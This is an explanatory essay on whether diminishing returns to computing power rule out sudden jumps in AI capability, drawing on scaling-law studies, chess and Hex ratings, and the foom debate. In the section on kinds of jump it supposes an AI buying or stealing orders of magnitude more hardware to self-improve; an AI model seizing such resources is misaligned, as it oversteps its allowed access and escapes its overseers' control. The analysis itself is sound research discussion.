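# Do diminishing returns to computing power rule out sudden jumps in AI capability?

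## What is the argument, and what would count as a jump?

Returns diminish when each added unit of a resource brings a smaller gain than the unit before it. A second tonne of fertiliser, for example, helps a field less than the first did. In artificial intelligence, the resource is usually computing power, and its returns often diminish severely. Each equal gain in performance then requires multiplying computing power by a constant factor, so going from 1,000 machines to 2,000 helps about as much as going from one to two. A range in which a resource follows this pattern is an exponential-resource regime.

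The pattern bears on an old dispute about how AI might develop. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People on internet forums later nicknamed the idea "foom". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's claim into a question about returns, asking how much further a mind improves when it reinvests its gains in improving itself.

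Sceptics of sudden jumps argue that if each step up in capability takes twice as much computing power as the last, progress has to be gradual, and no machine will suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The strength of this argument depends on how far the pattern extends and on what counts as a sudden jump.

### A rule with one admitted exception

*The Curve of Capability* (rwallace, 2010), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, is an early and unusually explicit statement of the sceptical case. It begins by comparing two memory upgrades. In the late 1980s, rwallace added half a megabyte to an Amiga 500, and some two decades later added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet the two felt much the same and were about equally useful. The essay's explanation is that each upgrade doubled the machine's existing memory, and that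 as a general rule "each doubling tends to bring about the same increase in capability".

The essay then gives five examples. Chess programs gain a roughly constant number of rating points per doubling of computing power. Each generation of computer chips takes twice the computing power of the last to design in a given time. Rockets, from the first liquid-fuelled ones to Apollo, needed orders of magnitude more energy for each qualitative advance. A programmer can write something noticeably better in two years than in one, but one extra day after the first year makes no noticeable difference. Nervous systems range from hundreds of neurons in a worm to billions in the larger vertebrates, and in rwallace's reading, each advance here also required multiplying the number of neurons.

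In the essay, rwallace acknowledges one exception to the rule. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over five or six million years, which is fewer than two doublings. That growth took the lineage from almost no symbolic intelligence to the fully general kind. rwallace attributes this to lopsidedness, in which a system is highly developed in most respects but lacks one ability that would make the rest far more useful.

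Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. In many fields, over the range that people have observed, each doubling of resources brings about the same gain in capability.
2. This pattern is a general law, so it also holds for AI systems stronger than any that exist.
3. The human step broke the law only because the ape brain lacked a single ability and was otherwise highly developed.
4. Computing has no such gap, since researchers have worked on every path that looked even slightly promising.
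5. Therefore AI will not race ahead of the resources that go into it.

The argument depends on the step from premise 1 to premise 2, which extends observations of existing systems to every system that anyone might ever build.

### From a measured range to everything beyond it

A commenter under the essay objected to this step, pointing out that diminishing returns within a certain range do not rule out a phase transition outside it. A phase transition is a change in a system's behaviour over a narrow range of some smoothly varying quantity, as when water boils. The commenter also found the treatment of the human case unconvincing, because the essay acknowledges one transition and then explains it away. This is a serious complaint, because if a law can survive its one clear counterexample on the grounds that the counterexample had special causes, somebody has to say in advance which causes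 count as special. Otherwise people could explain away the next jump in the same way after it had happened.

Yudkowsky illustrates the logical point with a story from physics. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile and was slowly withdrawing a rod that absorbed neutrons. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. After each pull on the rod, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new plateau. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would not settle. This pull raised k just past 1, to 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or an increase by a factor of about 16,000. Fermi predicted this because he had a theory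 of what the neutrons were doing, whereas anyone who had only the record of the earlier pulls would have forecast another plateau.

The story should not be taken to show more than that. Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy, and the pile was not a case of diminishing returns. Below the threshold, one neutron fed into the pile produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is ten when k is 0.9, a hundred when it is 0.99, and a thousand when it is 0.999. The level at which the neutron count settled was rising more and more steeply as k approached 1, and an attentive observer could have seen this as a warning. Still, the pattern of levelling off held below the threshold and failed above it.

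A measured range is still useful. The two memory upgrades lie twelve doublings apart, and a pattern that has held across twelve doublings is decent evidence about the thirteenth. It is poor evidence about the fortieth, and even poorer evidence about a machine that works on a different principle. The essay itself includes an example of a change in principle. In the 1990s and early 2000s, some of the strongest programs for the board game Go gained nothing from faster hardware. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it partly at random, and Go programs began to improve with each doubling much as chess programs did. rwallace counts this as confirmation because Go joined the curve, but it could equally be read as a new method replacing one curve with another.

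The step to premise 2 needs a reason why the pattern must hold everywhere. When another commenter asked for one, rwallace conceded that there was no rigorous model and sketched two ideas. The first comes from the theory of computation. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems no fast method can find a solution in every case, even though checking a proposed solution is quick. The second is a generalised form of Amdahl's law, an engineering principle about jobs with several parts. If one part takes 10% of the time, eliminating it makes the whole job only about 11% faster.

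Both ideas have some force, but neither closes the gap. The conjecture about P and NP concerns the hardest cases of a problem, while designers of chips or programs can usually make do with good solutions to ordinary cases. Amdahl's law explains why most improvements disappoint, but it also implies that an occasional one will be enormous, because removing a part that takes 99% of the time makes the job a hundred times faster. Whether AI has any such bottleneck left is a question of fact, and premise 4 is an unsupported answer to it.

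### A version that starts from the search

Yudkowsky examines a stronger form of the argument, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". It starts from a mechanism rather than generalising from cases, as the 2010 essay does. For most interesting tasks known to computer science, a linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, because the spaces of possible solutions are exponentially large and the solutions that are easy to find run out early.

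A small calculation shows why size has this effect. Suppose a program plans ahead by trying every sequence of moves, with thirty options at each move. It must examine thirty sequences to look one move ahead, 900 to look two moves ahead, and 30ⁿ to look n moves ahead. If it can examine a million sequences, it can look about four moves ahead, and examining a thousand times as many extends that to about six.

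The fizzle then follows from reinvestment. If an AI puts cognitive work w into improving itself and gets back log(w), it can add that to its original work and get log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is a million and the logarithms are base 10, the first round yields 6 and the second yields 6.0000026. In the accompanying scenario, engineers can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and hardly anyone finds them worth the money.

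This version is harder to dismiss, since a mechanism can apply beyond the range in which it has been observed. But it has its own weakness, because the logarithm describes a fixed method. If a better method immediately rules out all but three of the thirty options at each move, the same million examinations reach twelve moves deep instead of four, with no added computing power. The reinvestment formula also adds the gain to the original work as though one unit of intelligence were worth one unit of labour, and that choice of units is much of the reason the formula produces a fizzle.

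Yudkowsky compares this position with two others. The first models AI on the steady exponential growth of the world economy, and allows for an economy that doubles in anything from a month to a year. He attributes it roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who had not confirmed the description. Yudkowsky defends the second, which holds that the evolution of human ancestors did not require exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in cognition, and that an AI could use its discoveries to make its own brain larger and faster, which people never could.

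### Equal additions or equal factors

"The same gain per doubling" can mean two things, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer has in mind. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources (R) adds the same amount to performance (P), so P = a + b·log₂R. Under power-law returns, each doubling multiplies performance by the same factor, so P = c·R^α, where the exponent α determines how steeply performance rises.

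Ten doublings multiply resources by 1,024. If each doubling adds 10 points (a logarithmic rule), the total gain is 100 points. If each doubling multiplies performance by 1.5 (a power law), performance ends up about 58 times as high. Returns diminish in both cases, but faster under the logarithmic rule. Starting from one unit of resources, the first 10 points under that rule require one more unit, and the last 10 require 512 more. A power law can have a factor other than 1.5, however.

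| Gain per doubling | After ten doublings | Exponent α | What each added unit brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | +100 points | none (logarithmic) | less than the one before |
| × 1.5 | about × 58 | 0.58 | less than the one before |
| × 2 | × 1,024 | 1 | the same |
| × 3 | × 59,049 | 1.58 | more than the one before |

In the discussion of the essay, a commenter called Perplexed, who had training in economics, took the curve of capability to be logarithmic and remarked that "the same amount" might mean either the same percentage or literally the same amount. rwallace replied that the curve was a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log graph, where each step along either axis stands for a multiplication. rwallace called chip design "perhaps the clearest example", since doublings of input there give repeated doublings of output. rwallace wanted to rule out growth faster than this,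 such as a series of doublings that each take half as long as the one before.

This clarification weakens the argument considerably. Every power law is a straight line on a log-log graph, with the exponent as its slope, and returns diminish only where the slope is below 1. Chip design, the essay author's favourite case, has a slope of exactly 1 if read literally, so doubling the input doubles the output. The essay opens with two memory upgrades that felt equally useful although one was thousands of times larger, and these fit a logarithmic curve. The two cases therefore follow different laws, and only the memory upgrades show the diminishing returns that sceptics want.

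Present-day discussions of AI mostly concern another quantity, the loss, which is the average error of a model's predictions and which training reduces. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the model's size, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. In a common form, the loss equals E + A·C^(−α), where C is the computation, E is a floor that more training can't lower, and A and α are fitted constants. If α were 0.05, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

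A power law has diminishing returns built into it. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on the phrase, therefore holds that people who talk of diminishing returns in scaling really mean results worse than the known power laws predict. Similarly, a jump is a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicts. Needing much more computing power to progress along the trend is not evidence for or against one.

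Measuring only computing power on the horizontal axis leaves out better algorithms. A commenter on the 2010 essay recalled RSA-129, a 129-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Forecasts that assumed only faster hardware said factoring it would take at least hundreds of years, but new methods made it possible far sooner. To count such advances, researchers use "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. A method that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result counts as a tenfold increase. With this adjustment, an apparent leap can turn out to be a step along the curve, though it is just as sudden for the people who live through it.

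### Three kinds of jump

Whether a jump occurred depends on what is being measured and which trend it is compared with. rwallace accepts that the atomic bomb was a discontinuity in physics, because nuclear explosives hold about a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. But rwallace argues that there was no discontinuity in effects, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed numbers of people comparable to those killed in the firebombing of Tokyo, and the project had taken 130,000 workers and two billion dollars. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply different measures to the same event.

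In AI, "jump" can mean at least three things, and an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others.

One kind of jump is *a large gain from a small addition of resources*. Suppose a system has gained 10 points with each doubling of resources, and the next doubling brings 60. Premise 2 is meant to rule out this kind of jump, and the human step seems to be an example of it. Ruling it out requires knowing that the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range. Diminishing returns within that range don't show this, but a general mechanism might if it also covered changes of method.

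A jump could mean a large gain in a short time, and even a perfectly logarithmic curve allows that. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 10 points to a system's score, and computing power has doubled every year, so the system has gained 10 points a year. If its owners then obtain 1,024 times the computing power within a single year, that is ten doublings, and the system gains 100 points in that year, in line with the same curve. Yudkowsky describes one way this might happen, in which an AI buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware on existing servers. A sudden improvement in algorithms would have a similar effect by raising effective compute. Ruling out such jumps therefore requires the premise that neither hardware nor algorithms can improve much faster than before. That premise may well be true, since chip factories take years to build, but it is a claim about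 industry and research, and it doesn't follow from the shape of a returns curve.

*Runaway self-improvement.* In recursive self-improvement, an AI uses its gains in ability to produce its next gains. In the runaway case, each round comes faster than the last. Whether this happens depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose a system puts all its output into acquiring more resources. Each doubling of its resources requires twice as much output as the one before, but the system also produces more after each doubling. If output rises by a factor of 1.5 per doubling, each doubling takes a third longer than the one before, and growth slows. If output doubles, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If output triples, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the second takes eight months and the third a little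 over five. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into three years, though some physical limit would stop the growth long before that. All three systems appear as straight lines on the log-log graph.

So a straight line does not rule out the accelerating doublings that rwallace meant it to rule out. The argument also needs the premise that the slope is no greater than 1 once the system is working on itself. *Why AI may not foom*, another essay in this debate, comes closer to stating what is required. It ties the pace of self-improvement to the AI's available hardware and the ease of finding further improvements. Twice the hardware should mean upgrades at about twice the rate, if the search for them can be divided efficiently among machines. But the AI will tend to make the easiest and most fruitful improvements first, so later ones deliver less. On this account, self-improvement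 runs away unless improvements become harder to find quickly enough to outweigh the AI's growing ability to find them.

The 2010 essay also treats it as essential to "foom" that a small group pulls away from the rest of the world. rwallace's separate argument against that outcome is that engineers routinely copy one another's advances, whereas dolphins could not copy the genes behind human intelligence. If that is right, it limits how long any one group could keep its lead, whatever the returns curve. It does not rule out a jump, because a jump that every laboratory reproduced within months would still count as one.

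## How fast do gains shrink as computing power grows, and does the answer depend on the scale of measurement?

The argument's first premise, that each doubling of resources brings the same gain, is easiest to check in board games, because players receive numerical ratings based on their results. The usual system, Elo, was designed for chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 75%, whether the two are beginners or masters. Average club players are rated around 1500, and grandmasters above 2500.

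### Board games

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power the programs used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For Go, the gain was 246 points, or about 74 per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, had planned its hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase, or about 60 per doubling.

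The pattern comes from the way chess programs search, since each further move they look ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine. Prost (2012) recounts in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* that the computer scientist Ken Thompson experimented with Belle, the leading chess machine of the early 1980s, and found that searching one extra ply (a move by one side) added about 200 points. Combined with the 242-point figure, this implies that searching one ply deeper takes nearly seven times the computing power. A typical chess position offers about thirty legal moves, so programs evidently skip most of the possible lines.

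Computer chess improved steadily despite severely diminishing returns to computing power. The best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line from about 1500 points in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011. Over the longer period Thompson and colleagues studied, programs gained 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that growth would add about 34 points a year. Steady progress therefore accompanied exponential growth in computing power, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as such growth becomes more expensive.

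They report similar patterns outside games. Ten times the computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree and predictions of how proteins fold by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. At the oil company BP, it was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in the drilling success rate. The BP pattern cannot continue for long, because three such rises would push the success rate above 100%.

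All these figures are historical correlations. Hardware and programming methods improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit can attribute the effects of one to the other. In the chess data, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But Thompson's team also cites a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. This suggests that algorithms played a larger role, and that some of the 73 points per doubling probably came from better software.

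Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this problem by keeping the method fixed. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The training method was AlphaZero, in which a network learns by playing against itself, using a search through future moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, had them play about 700 million games, and anchored their ratings to a program that plays perfectly on these board sizes.

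For each amount of training computation, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached. On every board, the curve was flat at first, while the networks played no better than at random. It then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, by about 500 points per tenfold increase or 150 per doubling, and flattened again at perfect play. Curves fitted to the small boards accurately predicted results on the larger ones. Jones had wondered whether performance would show spikes, which might mean that a network had hit on some key insight. There were none, but Jones cautioned that this might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

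In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found the same kind of line in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. To check whether the rating system itself might be producing the line, they excluded all games between two AlphaZero networks and recalculated the ratings using only games that involved solvers, which are programs that work out the true value of a position. The relation between a network's size and its strength barely changed.

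### Language models

Language models have no opponent to beat, so researchers usually measure their loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that the loss falls along a power law as a model gets more computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). AI companies built much larger models partly because of this finding.

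Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, emphasizes how small the exponents are. For computation, the exponent is about 0.05, as in the earlier example, so halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. In OpenAI's own chart, the loss likewise falls from 6 to 3 as computation grows a millionfold. The result is sensitive to small changes in the exponent, however. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the loss would take about 100,000 times the computation. By Ord's figures, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters.

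In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a second set of measurements, known as Chinchilla after their model. Ord points out that their curve for computation bends away from a straight line on a log-log graph, so improvement took even more computation than a power law would predict. A floor under the loss would produce such a bend. If no model can get below a loss of 1.5 and the current model is at 2.0, only the remaining 0.5 can be improved. Halving it brings the total down to 1.75, a reduction of one-eighth. A plot of the total loss will therefore show returns fading, while the part above the floor may still follow an unbroken power law.

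Ord also gives a comparison that does not depend on the loss. OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before, and each was a noticeable improvement. He remarks that in most areas of life, people would hope for a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take a continuing need for such increases as a sign that things were going badly.

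Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used in training has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. Together these raise effective compute about twelvefold a year. But Ord thinks better algorithms only lower a constant multiplier in the formula and leave the exponent unchanged.

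This may not hold for every method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes methods that save a larger share of the computation in larger training runs. For instance, a hypothetical method might halve the computation needed for a run of 10¹⁵ operations but cut it by a factor of 1,000 for a run of 10²⁵. If the saving grew steadily between those sizes, an exponent of 0.05 would rise to about 0.063, and halving the loss would take about 55,000 times the computation instead of a million times. Such a method would change the steepness of the curve as well as its height.

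Since 2024, AI companies have also relied on two newer uses of computation. These are reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, and inference, the computation used to run a finished model, which grows when the model reasons at length before it answers. In October 2025 Ord estimated the returns to both, mainly from charts OpenAI had released. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, about 100 times as much inference raised a model's score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same improvement took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

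Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first, because companies had started with so little of it that multiplying the amount hardly affected the total cost. Ord estimated that a further gain as large as the one between successive GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Such an increase is infeasible once this kind of training makes up half the cost of a model. His estimate assumes that methods stay as they were in 2025.

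### The same results in different units

Diminishing returns look more or less severe depending on the units. Suppose a chess program gains 70 Elo points per doubling of computing power, and plays against a copy of itself on a slower machine. Under the Elo formula, its odds of winning are 10^(d/400), where d is the rating difference. With twice the computing power, the odds are about 1.5 to 1. Each further doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so after ten doublings in total they are about 56 to 1.

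Whether the program's gains shrink depends on how the same games are measured. Its rating has risen by 70 points with each doubling of computing power. Its gains in the share of games won have almost vanished, because the first doubling raised that share from 50% to 60% and the tenth raised it from 97.4% to 98.3%. Its odds of winning have grown by a larger amount with every doubling.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that if Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, playing strength follows a power law. The exponent is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in computation, divided by 400. Strength here is a number assigned to each player so that the ratio of two players' numbers gives the odds of one beating the other.

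| Estimate | Elo points per tenfold increase | Elo points per doubling | Effect of a doubling on the odds | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's designers, chess | 200 | 60 | × 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Thompson and colleagues, chess | 242 | 73 | × 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Thompson and colleagues, Go | 246 | 74 | × 1.53 | 0.62 |
| Jones, Hex | 500 | 150 | × 2.38 | 1.25 |

Even when the gain is measured in odds, returns diminish in chess and Go, where the exponent is below 1, but they increase in Hex, where it is above 1. The games are not fully comparable, because the chess figures are for computing power used during play and the Hex figures are for computing power used in training. Jones found that ten times as much training makes up for about fifteen times less search during play.

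Jones summarises the Hex result more roughly, saying that a network wins about two-thirds of its games against an opponent with half the computation. A two-thirds win rate means odds of 2 to 1 and an exponent of exactly 1. Jones compares this with a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as their opponent wins two-thirds of the time, because they hold two-thirds of the numbers. Each extra draw improves their odds by the same amount. Yet their Elo rating rises by 120 points each time their draws double, so anyone who saw only the ratings would conclude that returns were diminishing severely.

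The choice of scale also affects one of Thompson and colleagues' main conclusions. They find that linear improvements take exponentially more computing power, and they contrast this with standard economic theory, which assumes a power law between inputs and outputs. For chess and Go, this contrast comes from the rating scale. Measured as odds of winning, their results are power laws with an exponent of about 0.6.

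Exam scores can be converted to odds in the same way. A model that improves from 20% to 80% raises its odds of answering each question correctly from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a sixteenfold increase. Achieving that increase with 100 times as much inference gives an exponent of 0.6, about the same as in chess, while achieving it with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives 0.3. Inference still does better than reinforcement learning, as it did in percentages, because changing the units of output cannot reverse a comparison between two ways of achieving the same improvement.

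The appropriate scale depends on what the capability is for. Odds matter in a contest, while a hospital that needs a correct diagnosis cares about the share of errors. Ord says that measures of AI quality scale very poorly with resources, but he allows that effects in the world may scale much better, and that the financial returns to a better system might even grow faster than its cost.

### Long tasks

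The choice of scale matters a great deal for tasks with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the length it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made up of short questions can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on such a test, yet it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. If a model's task length doubled every year, starting from one step, its accuracy per step would rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. The yearly gains in accuracy would keep shrinking while task length kept doubling. When the paper appeared, the length of software tasks that leading models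 could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

However, the formula relates task length to accuracy, and greater accuracy takes more computation. When errors are rare, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so making a tenth as many errors allows tasks ten times as long. If each such reduction in errors takes 100 times as much computation, then so does each tenfold increase in task length.

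| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Computation, on this assumption | Steps per unit of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 99% | 69 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,000,000 | 0.007 |

Here each fraction of a percentage point of accuracy adds greatly to the length, while the return on each unit of computation falls by a factor of ten from one row to the next. If the error rate falls as C^(−α), where C is computation, the length grows as C^α. If α were 0.05, as found for the loss, doubling the length would take a million times the computation. Returns would increase only if α were above 1. Errors per step and loss are different quantities, so α has to be measured experimentally for errors per step.

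Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that models would fail only through unreliability. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested two families of models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn.

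Even so, the best of them, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. But each family offered at most four sizes, and the researchers declined to derive a scaling law from so few. They also compared models by size rather than by the computation used to train them.

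Fifteen turns is far fewer than the 69 that a constant accuracy of 99% would allow, because accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more likely a model was to make another at the hundredth turn. Making models larger did not remove this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate however many errors the record contained.

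The researchers then asked for many additions in a single turn and measured the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six additions. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet 432, xAI's Grok 4 384 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, lengths of 2,176 and 432 would correspond to accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948%. A fivefold difference in length can therefore come from a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. The results don't include the computation used to build each model, so they don't measure the return on computation.

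### Intelligence as a logarithm

A bolder version of the premise, proposed in 2026, is that intelligence itself is the logarithm of effective compute. The argument for it rests on test scores, which follow an S-shaped curve on any one test as models improve. The curve is symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, but skewed when plotted against effective compute itself. On most tests, models go from nearly all wrong answers to nearly all right ones within one or two tenfold increases in effective compute. Psychologists find similar S-curves when they plot people's chance of answering a given question correctly against their IQ. Matching the two kinds of curve suggests that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, and plausibly anywhere from 25 to 100. At 50 points each, it would take 18 tenfold increases to go from an IQ of 100 to one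 of 1,000.

Critics reply that the design of the tests produces the shape of the curves. Designers don't release tests that existing models already pass, and they choose questions hard enough to keep a test useful for a while. Scores also have to level off as they approach 100%. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. Defenders answer that the logarithmic scale gives the simplest description of the data.

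Simplicity is a good reason for drawing the graph that way, but it does not settle how much practical difference each step on the scale makes. The psychologists' model defines ability so that equal steps multiply the odds of a right answer by equal factors, as Elo does with the odds of winning. Ability measured this way grows with the logarithm of computation whenever the odds grow as a power of computation. The defenders accept that a lead of 100 IQ points would let an AI reliably beat its opponents in contests that depend on intelligence, so slow growth on this scale is compatible with large practical advantages. There is also little basis for talking about an IQ of 1,000, because the IQ scale comes from comparing people with one another and good data stop at about 145.

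### Other curves, and better methods

Yudkowsky lists about a dozen cases in which people or machines invest in solving problems, and many of them do not follow the logarithmic curve of chess ratings, which counts against a general law of diminishing returns. The chip maker Intel spent exponentially more money and research time on successive generations of processors, but the number of operations the processors could perform grew at a faster exponential rate. World economic output has grown faster than population. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books written in Europe rose faster than exponentially for a time.

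Science may be an example of the opposite. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that in many fields, exponentially growing effort yields roughly constant progress each year. Adding people to a single problem can also bring disappointing returns. In 1999 Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won.

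Yudkowsky concludes that no single rule covers all these cases. But most of the processes behaved regularly over time, which suggests to him that each curve reflects the mechanism behind it. He therefore recommends modelling the causes instead of picking the historical case that seems most like AI. For chess, that would mean modelling how a program's strength depends on both its computing power and the time programmers had spent improving it.

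His comparison of two chess programs shows how much the second factor can matter. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program for ordinary personal computers, was rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. At 242 points per tenfold increase, cutting Deep Blue's computing power to Rybka's level should have lowered its rating by about 170 points, yet Rybka was about 500 points ahead. Better software therefore added about 670 points, as much as multiplying the computing power nearly 600 times. Each doubling of hardware could still have added as many points as before, but from a much higher starting point.

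The estimate is rough because the two programs earned their ratings against different opponents. The count of floating-point operations also leaves out much of the work done by Deep Blue's 480 specialised chess processors. Including that work would raise the estimates of both Deep Blue's computing power and how much the software had improved.

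## Can a smooth curve with diminishing returns contain or precede a jump?

The performance curves for chess, Hex and language models are smooth through most of the ranges that researchers have measured. Mathematically, a smooth curve with diminishing returns can still lead up to a jump. Suppose performance equals log₂R, where R is the amount of resources, so that each doubling adds one point. A second function could equal log₂R below 2²⁰ (about a million) units and log₂R + 50 from there on. Someone with perfectly accurate measurements at every point below 2²⁰ could not tell which function they had, but under the second function the next unit of resources would add about fifty points.

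Real systems seldom change that abruptly, but the same argument holds for a gentler rise. Let x be the number of doublings so far, and add 50/(1 + e^(−2(x−40))) to the logarithmic curve. This term adds an S-shaped rise of 50 points centered on the fortieth doubling, most of it within about two doublings. At the twentieth doubling it contributes roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ points, which no test could detect. Ruling out such functions requires an assumption about the shape of the curve beyond the data.

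One candidate is that returns diminish at every level of resources. This excludes both functions, but the gain per doubling can still grow, because each doubling contains twice as many units as the last. Suppose performance follows log₂R up to a million units and then continues in a straight line at the slope it has reached. No unit adds more than the one before it, yet the next doubling adds 1.44 points instead of 1, the one after that adds 2.9, and ten doublings add 1,476 points instead of 10. Assuming that returns diminish everywhere also means assuming most of what the sceptics set out to show.

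These functions show only that a jump is logically possible. Stronger evidence comes from models of learning in which the same process produces both smooth curves and sudden changes.

### Sudden skills beneath a smooth total

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed such a model to explain why the loss of language models falls along a power law. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most used ones first. They also suppose that frequency of use follows a power law, so the k-th most used quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

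If each missing skill adds the same amount of error whenever the text requires it, the loss above the floor is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills the network still lacks. Once the network has learned n skills, that combined frequency is roughly proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law.

With α = 1, the second skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and the hundredth a ten-thousandth as often. The table gives the loss as a multiple of the amount by which learning the first skill reduces it.

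| Skills learned | Loss left above the floor | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |

After a model has learned a hundred skills, learning the next one removes about 1% of the remaining loss, too little to notice on a graph of total loss. But performance on the predictions that depend on that skill goes from nothing to complete.

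Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills a network can hold and, with α = 1, halves its loss. They also assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. Examples of rare skills accumulate slowly, so learning twice as many skills takes four times the data. Repeating old text does not help, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), because it supplies no new rare skills.

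Each skill in this model takes up the same amount of the network's capacity, but returns diminish because the remaining skills are needed less often. At an exponent of 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured in one family of language models, halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. The loss weights each skill by how often it is needed to predict text. Spotting the flaw in a proof may matter in one sentence out of a million, so a network could learn to do this with almost no effect on its average error.

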